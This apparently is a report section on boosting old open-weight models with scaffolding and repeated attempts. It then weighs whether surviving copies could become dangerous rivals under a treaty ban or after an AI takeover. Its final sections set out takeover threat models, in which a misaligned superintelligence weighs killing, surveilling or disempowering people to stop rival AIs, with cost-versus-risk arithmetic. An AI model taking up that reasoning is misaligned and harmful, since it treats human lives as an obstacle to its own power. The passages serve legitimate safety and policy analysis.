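People can also get more out of an old model without changing its weights, by giving it better software and more time to run. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. Scaffolding, the software around the model, lets it use a computer, keep notes and try again after a failure. Good scaffolding can help a very small model enormously, but it usually helps a large model less. Extra running time can help models of any size, but mainly on problems where a program can check the answers.

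### The parts of an agent

Most agents run on a loop, often called ReAct. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

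Tools make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that has written a faulty program can run it and read the error message.

An agent needs memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the scaffolding has to summarise older text or move it into files that the model can search. The scaffolding can also store skills. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft. Voyager saved the programs it wrote for simple actions and combined them into programs for harder ones, so it could learn new skills without changes to the model's weights.

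Some scaffolds add planning. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several other copies of the same model propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

A scaffold can also check the work before accepting it. Mingbird, a free program for running small models on home computers, doesn't let the model finish while a required file is missing or a test is failing. Other scaffolds run many attempts and keep one that passes, or split a task among agents that exchange messages.

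### Gains measured in training computation

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements as different as a calculator and a planning loop. They converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have had to increase the training computation to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model. C′ is the computation needed to train a similar model that does as well without the improvement.

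For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on these tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but it did not significantly improve the model's translation.

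| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, facts and arithmetic | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompts to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions, on programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Rating 100 answers and choosing the best, on maths | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

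These figures are from 2023 or earlier and are not a reliable guide to current models. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a recent open-weight model already has much of this gain in its weights. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already found that step-by-step prompts helped newer models less. They also took their results from other papers, whose writers may have chosen tests that favored their own methods.

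The table's last column is more useful for judging a surviving copy. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses a hypothesis that computation spent running a model can replace computation spent training it one for one, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. LATS and the method of rating 100 answers both seem to have gained less than a one-for-one exchange would give, though their gains are only lower bounds. If the hypothesis is roughly right, people who can't afford ten times the training could run their model for ten times as long instead, and would have to multiply the running time by ten again to match each further tenfold increase in training.

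Later researchers have mostly applied the measure to training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) leaves out methods that work only when a model runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the measure to improvements whose value changes with the amount of computation, so a gain found on one model may not carry over to a much larger one. No newer set of estimates for scaffolding seems to be as broad as the one from 2023. Researchers now usually report the change in a test score instead.

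### Making many attempts

The simplest way to use more computation is to let a model try the same problem repeatedly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, up to 250 independent attempts at each fault and ran the software's own tests on every result.

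The DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two closed models, fixed 43% with one attempt. Using the same scaffold, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt by either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less than a third as much.

The share of problems solved by at least one attempt often follows a curve:

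share solved ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results. A curve through the DeepSeek model's scores at 1 and 250 attempts has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. It gives about 70% at 2,500 attempts, so ten times as many attempts would add only 14 percentage points to the score at 250.

Repeated attempts don't help if the model's chance of success is practically zero. The Pythia models, which are fully open and have up to 12 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competition programming problems and solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained too little code.

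When a model makes many attempts at a problem, someone or something also has to pick out the right answer. On a set of maths problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 82.9% at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers then chose one answer per problem without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score them. The best of these methods got 40.5% of the problems right, and more attempts raised that only to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer fails on hard problems because a wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

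A checker has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 250 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 3.5 answers from 250 attempts, and only one of those would be right. A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts a wrong answer, but ordinary software tests often do. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many fixes that pass such tests. The jump from 15.9% to 56% therefore probably overstates the gain in useful fixes.

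### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

The elaborate agent software that companies have built doesn't reliably beat a simple loop. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Neither difference in time horizon was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

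METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, up to 32 million per attempt, and its time horizon barely changed. The test may slightly underrate the commercial products, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's agents worked alone. Still, a group with an old copy of a model will probably lose little if it has saved only a basic scaffold.

Tests on shorter coding tasks support the same conclusion, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software. With Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, three scaffolds scored between 73.2% and 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A deliberately minimal one, mini-SWE-agent, scored 76.8%. It had scored only 52.8% with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so changing the model mattered far more than adding features to the scaffold. Extra features can even hurt performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the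 Harness* (2026) lists a case where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

However, a poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold altered scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct scored lowest of four scaffolds on customer-service tasks with all three models tested. There were only 15 tasks, and repeating one of the tests changed its score by about half the largest difference between scaffolds.

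*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for elaborate scaffolds. It tested three scaffolds with five closed models on research questions that require web pages, files and code. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 percentage points higher with a scaffold that separated planning from action than with ReAct. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points. Starace had expected better models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

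The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, and Starace switched off the models' own reasoning. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan could easily help more when the model isn't already reasoning at length. METR's result is therefore a better guide to long software tasks, but Starace's is a good reason to try more than one scaffold.

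Small models need much more help. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared their scaffold with three others on 18 tasks that required a model to produce working files. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird's lead over the best other scaffold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| 4 billion | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.21 |
| 12 billion | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
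| 35 billion | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

With scaffolds other than Mingbird, the smallest model usually stopped before producing any answer. Of 54 attempts, 53 ended within two minutes, although the model had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird kept the model working. In a separate test, switching off five of Mingbird's six completion checks lowered the smallest model's score from 0.86 to 0.71. Instructing the model to check its own work didn't help the other scaffolds catch up with Mingbird.

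Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks. On an outside test, Mingbird's lead over a plain agent was much smaller, with scores of 0.86 and 0.79. A later version of Mingbird with more features scored 0.13 lower than the original on nine of the tasks when run with the smallest model.

Using two scaffolds may be better than perfecting one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 of 39 tasks) with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Each scaffold solved six tasks that the other failed, so together they solved 38. Some of the difference is luck, since two runs with the same scaffold would also differ. But a group with a reliable checker could use both scaffolds and keep whichever answer passed.

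### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive example of agents working on a large scale is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours. The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

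Researchers at OpenAI directed much of this. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

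Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". This agrees with Willison (2026), who estimated that the tokens for this solution and OpenAI's attempts at other problems would cost $15 million in total at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

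OpenAI has not published how well one agent or a hundred would have done on the same problem, so outsiders cannot tell how much the other agents added. The model itself mattered. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), it was not available to the public, and OpenAI called it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra.

The same number of agents running on a weaker model could make no progress. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If a weaker model's chance is 1 in 10 million per attempt, that falls to 0.1%. Agents that share ideas can do better than independent ones, but they need to find some correct partial results and recognise which ones are correct.

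### What an offline copy loses

A copy cut off from the internet can still use most kinds of scaffolding, because the loop, the notes, the tests and Lean all run on an ordinary computer. Mingbird needs a connection only for optional web search.

Losing web access would hurt most on factual questions. In OpenAI's biology test, described earlier, much of gpt-oss's improvement came from using a browser. People could replace part of the web with saved pages, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes agents. In an older experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, letting a model look up similar passages in a stored database improved its score on one text-prediction test as much as 43 times the training computation would have, but barely helped on two others. A saved library must contain the right material, and survivors may not know in advance what that is.

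The copy would also have no stronger model to guide it. Companies can use their best model to plan the work or judge the results while cheaper models do most of the work. A lone model has to check its own answers, and Wang and Huang note that models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback. People with two different surviving models could have each review the other's work, which might catch some mistakes. They would need a human expert to check anything a program can't test.

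The greatest loss may be in how many agents can run at once. OpenAI's agents together wrote an average of about 410,000 tokens per second. A laptop running DeepSeek V4 Flash has a limit of at least 47 tokens per second, according to the speed formula given earlier. A server is much faster, but still far below OpenAI's total.

### Attempts per day on one server

Suppose a group runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on a server with eight H100 chips and generates 5,000 tokens per second across all its agents. This assumed speed is less than 2% of what the chips could manage if arithmetic were the only limit, which allows for delays from slow memory and from reading long texts. The server would generate 432 million tokens per day.

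| Kind of attempt | Tokens per attempt | Attempts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Short code fix (assumed length) | 20,000 | 21,600 |
| Long software task, at METR's initial limit for Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 million | 54 |
| Work of one Navier–Stokes agent, on average | 13 million | 33 |

The group could make 250 attempts at each of 86 short problems every day. It would need between four and five days to make 250 attempts at one long task. A laptop generating 47 tokens per second could make about 200 short attempts per day, or complete half of one long attempt.

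The server would take about 300 days to write 130 billion tokens, as many as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, and ten servers would take about a month. A patient group could therefore produce that much text. The obstacle to matching OpenAI's result is that the group's model would be much weaker, and running it for longer might never make up the difference.

Checking also takes time. If the tests for each short code fix run for five minutes, the 21,600 attempts written in a day need 75 days of testing. To keep up, the group would have to run about 75 tests at once, which is possible on a large server but not on a laptop.

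Checking whether an AI research idea works often requires a training run. Testing 250 ideas with 1.3-hour runs, the length of the longest run in *Deep Ignorance*, would occupy a whole server for two weeks, and the agents running on that server would have to stop or move to another machine. An idea whose benefit appears only in a much larger model would take far longer to test. Repeated attempts therefore help a small group much more with writing research code than with finding out which ideas work.

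### Whether the gains add up

The gains from further training and scaffolding overlap when both fix the same weakness. Most of the failures OpenAI saw in its hacking version of gpt-oss came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Mingbird's scaffold corrects similar faults in small models without changing the models themselves. If a developer trains a model to avoid these faults, the scaffold has less to fix. This probably explains much of the drop in Mingbird's lead between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

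The published scores of open-weight models already include some of the gain from agent software, because METR's time horizons and the coding test results come from models working inside an agent loop. Adding a further gain for agent software to an open model's estimated horizon of 8 to 15 hours would count part of that gain twice.

Combining training with repeated attempts can work well, although the gains from each don't simply add. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 5% of the time, and training raises this to 40%. With one attempt, training adds 35 percentage points. With 50 attempts, the untrained model solves 92% of the problems and the trained model nearly all of them, so training adds only 8 points. But training still saves a lot of computation, because the trained model needs 5 attempts to reach a 90% chance of success and the untrained model needs 45.

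The base models tested by Yue and colleagues caught up in the same way. A group with plenty of running time and a good way to check answers could therefore skip some training, unless it needed a right answer on the first attempt.

AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, provides some direct evidence. Several improvements to its further training raised the share of problems solved by a 1-billion-parameter version from 6.7% to 12.4%. Adding a better method for choosing among 1,000 candidate programs then produced no measurable gain, leaving the score at 12.2%. But with all the improvements in place, giving a smaller version 1,000 times as many attempts was still worth more than a 100-fold increase in training computation.

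For Minerva, a maths model of the same period, taking the most common of many answers multiplied the compute-equivalent gain from fine-tuning by about 36 on one set of hard science problems, but by only 1.2 on easier school maths. Davidson and colleagues warn that some of these estimates are implausibly high. They also give no figure for this voting method without fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the two gains multiply.

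Agent software sometimes helps a model more when the model has been trained to use it. In *AgencyBench* (2026), two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, did 10.6% and 8.6% better with Anthropic's agent software than with the benchmark's own, possibly because their developers had trained them to work with it. The comparison covered only ten scenarios. A group with an old copy could also train it to work with particular agent software, by first choosing a simple program, then recording which attempts pass the tests and fine-tuning the copy on those.

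## Judging whether a surviving copy could grow into a rival

A surviving copy becomes dangerous only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to find the copy and get a machine that can run it. They need the skill and the desire to do something dangerous with it, and enough time before anyone stops them. Finally, the copy has to be capable enough for that purpose after any improvements they make.

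The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P = survival × running × people × time × capability

Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. "Time", for example, is the chance that nobody stops a skilled group that already has a working copy. If every factor were 50%, the product would be about 3%, so the whole chain can be unlikely even when no single step looks hard.

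Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also understate the danger. A group that manages to run a model with a trillion parameters is probably better than most at training it and at hiding. Someone who assumes an average group at every step will therefore use probabilities that are too low.

### Two illustrative settings

The table applies the chain to misuse, AI research and competition with a superintelligence. In the first two cases, governments have banned AI development worldwide and the period is ten years. Misuse means that somebody uses a copy to cause a disaster they could not have caused without it. Research means that a group uses a copy to build an AI clearly more powerful than any that existed when the ban began. In the last case, a hostile superintelligence is already in control. It leaves people alive but tries to stop them from building an AI it would have reason to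 fear.

The first number in each cell is for a low setting and the second is for a high one. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these chances.

| Step | Misuse | Research | Rival to a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a surviving copy | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 50% / 99% |
| The copy runs | 99% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 20% / 90% |
| Capable people hold it and want this result | 10% / 90% | 50% / 90% | 10% / 80% |
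| Nobody stops them in time | 50% / 90% | 2% / 60% | 0.1% / 10% |
| The copy reaches the necessary level | 40% / 90% | 10% / 50% | 0.01% / 5% |
| **All five steps** | **2% / 73%** | **0.09% / 27%** | **1 in a billion / 0.4%** |

The risk of misuse depends mostly on who uses the copies. Tests of Kimi K3 on a simulated network suggested that the best copies may already be capable enough for at least some attacks. An attack can also be over in hours, which leaves little time to stop it. But few people both want to cause a disaster and have the skill to supply what the model lacks, and nobody knows how many there are. A better copy would require less skill, so more of the people who want to cause a disaster would have enough.

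Most of the uncertainty about research is how long it would take. A group can make a copy better at programming in an afternoon, but a training run on the scale of Kimi K2.5's would need hundreds of chips for months. The servers for 512 chips would draw about 640 kilowatts before cooling, so whether the group succeeds depends mainly on whether inspectors can find a site of that size. After a collapse there might be no inspectors, but working chips, electricity and experts would be scarce.

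The values in the last column differ by a factor of more than three million between the settings, mostly because of the last two steps. A group would have to stay hidden from something much cleverer than a human inspector, and then build an AI capable of threatening it. Any single figure for this column is mostly a guess about those two steps.

These are also the chances of the whole outcome, and surviving copies account for only part of them, because people could train a new model without one. Having a copy of a model like Kimi K2 saves about four months for a group with 800 chips and about 18 years for a group with 16. Surviving copies therefore matter most to small groups, and a government with a secret data centre would hardly need them.

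### What a treaty would allow people to do with old models

How much time a group has under a ban depends partly on what the ban covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. MIRI was still promoting the treaty in May 2026, when it published a shorter version, *Summary* (2026).

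The draft forbids new training runs above 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to prevent large modifications to those models, but not to stop people from using them. They therefore count any further training of an older model as "post-training" and limit each run to 10^23 operations. A run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

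Much of the low-compute further training described earlier would remain legal. The longest run in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, slightly over the limit, but the later training of R1 itself took about 5 × 10^22, which inspectors could approve. Because the limit applies to each run separately, a working treaty would also need a rule for adding up runs on the same model.

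To enforce the limits, the draft bans clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a third of full speed, they would take about three weeks to perform 10^22 operations and seven months to perform 10^23. A patient group could therefore break the post-training limit on unmonitored hardware.

Memory would limit such a group more than speed would. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to train all the weights of a model with about 80 billion parameters, so for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, the group could train only an adapter.

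The draft is less strict about agent software. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" leaves out anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so people could apparently keep building better agent software for old models. This gap seems tolerable, because such software usually adds little to a large model that already works well in a simple loop. It would become serious if somebody found a way to get much more out of running a model for a long time.

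Better training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a legal run of 10^23 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^25 today. At that rate, a gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed could do the work of today's 16-chip cluster after about four years. Sudden advances would be harder to prepare for. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

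This is why the draft also bans some AI research, which its writers admit is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Surviving copies weaken that part of the plan. If an open-weight model can write training code and explain published papers, governments also have to worry about good programmers who have never worked at an AI company.

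Scher and colleagues judged their proposal technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But they warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The draft's 2025 examples of models that people could legally keep were DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A treaty signed now would also leave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model, in circulation.

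An earlier ban on publishing weights could have prevented this. In 2026, Interconnects predicted that the American government would ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, and said any such ban would be a big mistake. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Each release like this would give a group a more capable model to start from after a later halt.

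### Why a superintelligence might worry about people

A superintelligence could never be sure that it had found every copy, as with the offline drives in the earlier example. The treaty's inspectors would face the same problem, but a superintelligence might consider a solution that they would not.

Only people could turn a surviving copy into a research project. If they were all dead, the superintelligence would not need to find every copy. Surviving copies therefore add to Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, because the less certain an AI can be that it has found them all, the more it gains by acting against the people who could use them.

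Scher and colleagues also mention this motive, listing preventing "powerful competing AIs" as one reason an AI might kill people intentionally. The wider case for extinction does not depend on it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) leaves it out and explains the danger through an AI's use of resources.

A reviewer in Lawfare asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity at all. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself and think much faster than people. If they are right, the AI that takes over might be only slightly ahead of the best open-weight models of its day. A surviving copy would then be a much greater threat to it than to a mature superintelligence.

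### A frozen copy and an AI that keeps improving

The weights on a disk stay the same while the superintelligence improves. A commenter on Soares's post objected that a superintelligence would be much better than humanity at building the next one, so it should worry mainly about whether its own successors would keep its goals. Another commenter replied that it could have to worry about both its successors and a rival built by humans.

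A hidden group of people could quickly fall further behind a superintelligence even while improving its copy. In a made-up example, the superintelligence starts with a million times as much computing power as the group. It makes its methods ten times as efficient every year, while the group makes its own three times as efficient, which is the historical rate. After ten years, the group has improved its copy by a factor of nearly 60,000, but the superintelligence's advantage has grown from a factor of a million to about 170 billion.

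The answer changes if there is a limit to how much an AI's methods can be improved. The commenter who made the objection accepted this and said AIs built by people might matter if progress stopped not far above human level. In the example, if nobody could make the methods more than 100 times as efficient, the group would reach that limit in a little over four years. The superintelligence would keep its million-fold advantage in computers but gain nothing more from better methods.

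A million-fold advantage might be enough, just as an army of a billion soldiers would have little trouble with an army of a hundred. But soldiers are all about equally clever, and two AIs might not be. Nobody has seen a conflict between two superintelligent AIs, so it is hard to say how much damage the smaller one could do. Even if it could not win, it would still be worth preventing if it could destroy something valuable or become dangerous enough that the first AI had to bargain with it.

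The frozen-copy objection is therefore strong if a superintelligence has been in control for decades, but it is weak in the first months after a takeover, when the superintelligence's lead may be small and people still have their data centres and experts.

### Watching people or disabling their computers

An AI that feared a rival could do something other than kill everyone. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, and thought the police would use little energy compared with human bodies.

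Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a figure for that energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. If the police needed another 800 gigawatts, they would use about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would be a negligible amount for an AI that had covered the Sun with solar collectors.

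Watching everyone on Earth at 100 watts per person would take 800 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the world's present electricity supply. That would be a heavy demand for an AI that had only just taken over, but it could start with a smaller group. Watching 30,000 AI researchers at the same power per person would take 3 megawatts, less than many data centres use. The AI could also watch large computers, which are fewer than people and easier to pick out.

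Another commenter thought it would be easier to destroy humanity's technology than to kill everyone, because eight billion people without technology could not build a rival any time soon. The commenter added that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. Scher and colleagues think that without the existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI. A superintelligence could inspect the construction sites every few years and destroy what had been built.

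An AI that could kill everyone could probably also notice a serious attempt to rebuild a powerful AI. Killing eight billion people who are trying to stay alive seems at least as hard as spotting a building with 500 specialised chips in it. But these are different abilities, because some disasters kill people everywhere without anyone having to locate them, while hidden projects have to be found one site at a time. A group with 16 chips in a basement would be much harder to notice than a data centre.

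An AI could not be sure it had killed everyone, just as it could not be sure it had deleted every copy. An attack that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and the AI could not be sure where they all were. It might tolerate them, since scattered survivors without chip factories could not build much. But then it would have less reason to kill the other eight billion instead of taking away their factories. Killing them would still give the AI more time, because a small population would rebuild more slowly.

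Soares objects that people would keep trying to get round the watching proposal, so the police would have to succeed for as long as humanity existed. If the chance of failure were one in a billion each year, the chance of at least one failure over the Sun's remaining life of roughly five billion years would be more than 99%. This calculation assumes a constant risk, which is an odd assumption for an AI that keeps getting stronger. If the risk halved every year instead, the total risk over the whole period would be only about two in a billion.

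### Comparing a small risk with a small cost

An AI that placed no value on people would simply choose the cheaper policy. Measured as shares of everything it hopes to gain, it would kill people if

cost of killing + risk left afterwards < cost of watching + risk left while watching

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave figures for the right-hand side in his reply to Soares. He thought even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to guarding against people and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. His risk estimate is close to the low setting in the table. The high setting gives 0.4%, about four million times as much.

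On the high setting, the AI would have a serious reason to attack, but whether it did would depend on the risk. If an attack had a 1% chance of ending in the AI's own defeat, it would do better to leave people alone until it was stronger. At 0.1%, attacking would be safer, unless the AI had an easy way to disable computers.

By Christiano's figures the threat is tiny, but a completely indifferent AI might still kill people, because once it controlled the whole planet, doing so might take even less than a billionth of its resources. Yudkowsky makes this point with Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion. If a superintelligence left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about the same share of its income as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it.

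The same reasoning applies to people. If guarding against them takes few resources, that is a reason to spare them only if the AI has some reason to want them alive. Otherwise, even a small risk from them is enough reason to kill them.

### Whether the AI would care enough to spare people

Christiano therefore thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to preserve nature or avoid killing people they mostly ignore. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%. He expected the deaths to come mainly from wars between AIs, from weak AIs that could not otherwise keep themselves safe, and from AIs whose goals were incompatible with human survival.

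Soares replied that his post was only about an utterly indifferent AI. He thought a real one was moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. They mostly guess that an AI does not pick up preferences from whatever concepts its training text mentions.

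Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, either because it cared a little or because others might reward it for sparing them. One reader who accepted much of his reasoning put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Neither estimate is based on experiments, and most of the disagreement about extinction comes from how likely people think such a motive is.

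*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is closer to Greenblatt's position. It describes a likely future in which people survive, and perhaps live well, but never regain control. AIs that cared even slightly about human welfare could bring this about, since keeping people alive would take relatively few resources. Most of the danger of extinction would then come before the AIs had fully established themselves.

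That is also when a rival would worry an AI most. Greenblatt points out that a very small motive for sparing people would probably stop an AI from killing them as a by-product of building factories, but not from killing them to win or keep power. An AI without total dominance might improve its chances by exterminating most people. It might also prefer to keep some people as allies while it still needed help.

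By Greenblatt's estimates, this motive adds fairly little to the risk of extinction. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, killing people to gain or keep power has about a 5% chance of doing so. Fear of a rival AI is only one reason for such killing, and surviving copies would be only one source of that fear, alongside the remaining experts, chip factories and research papers.
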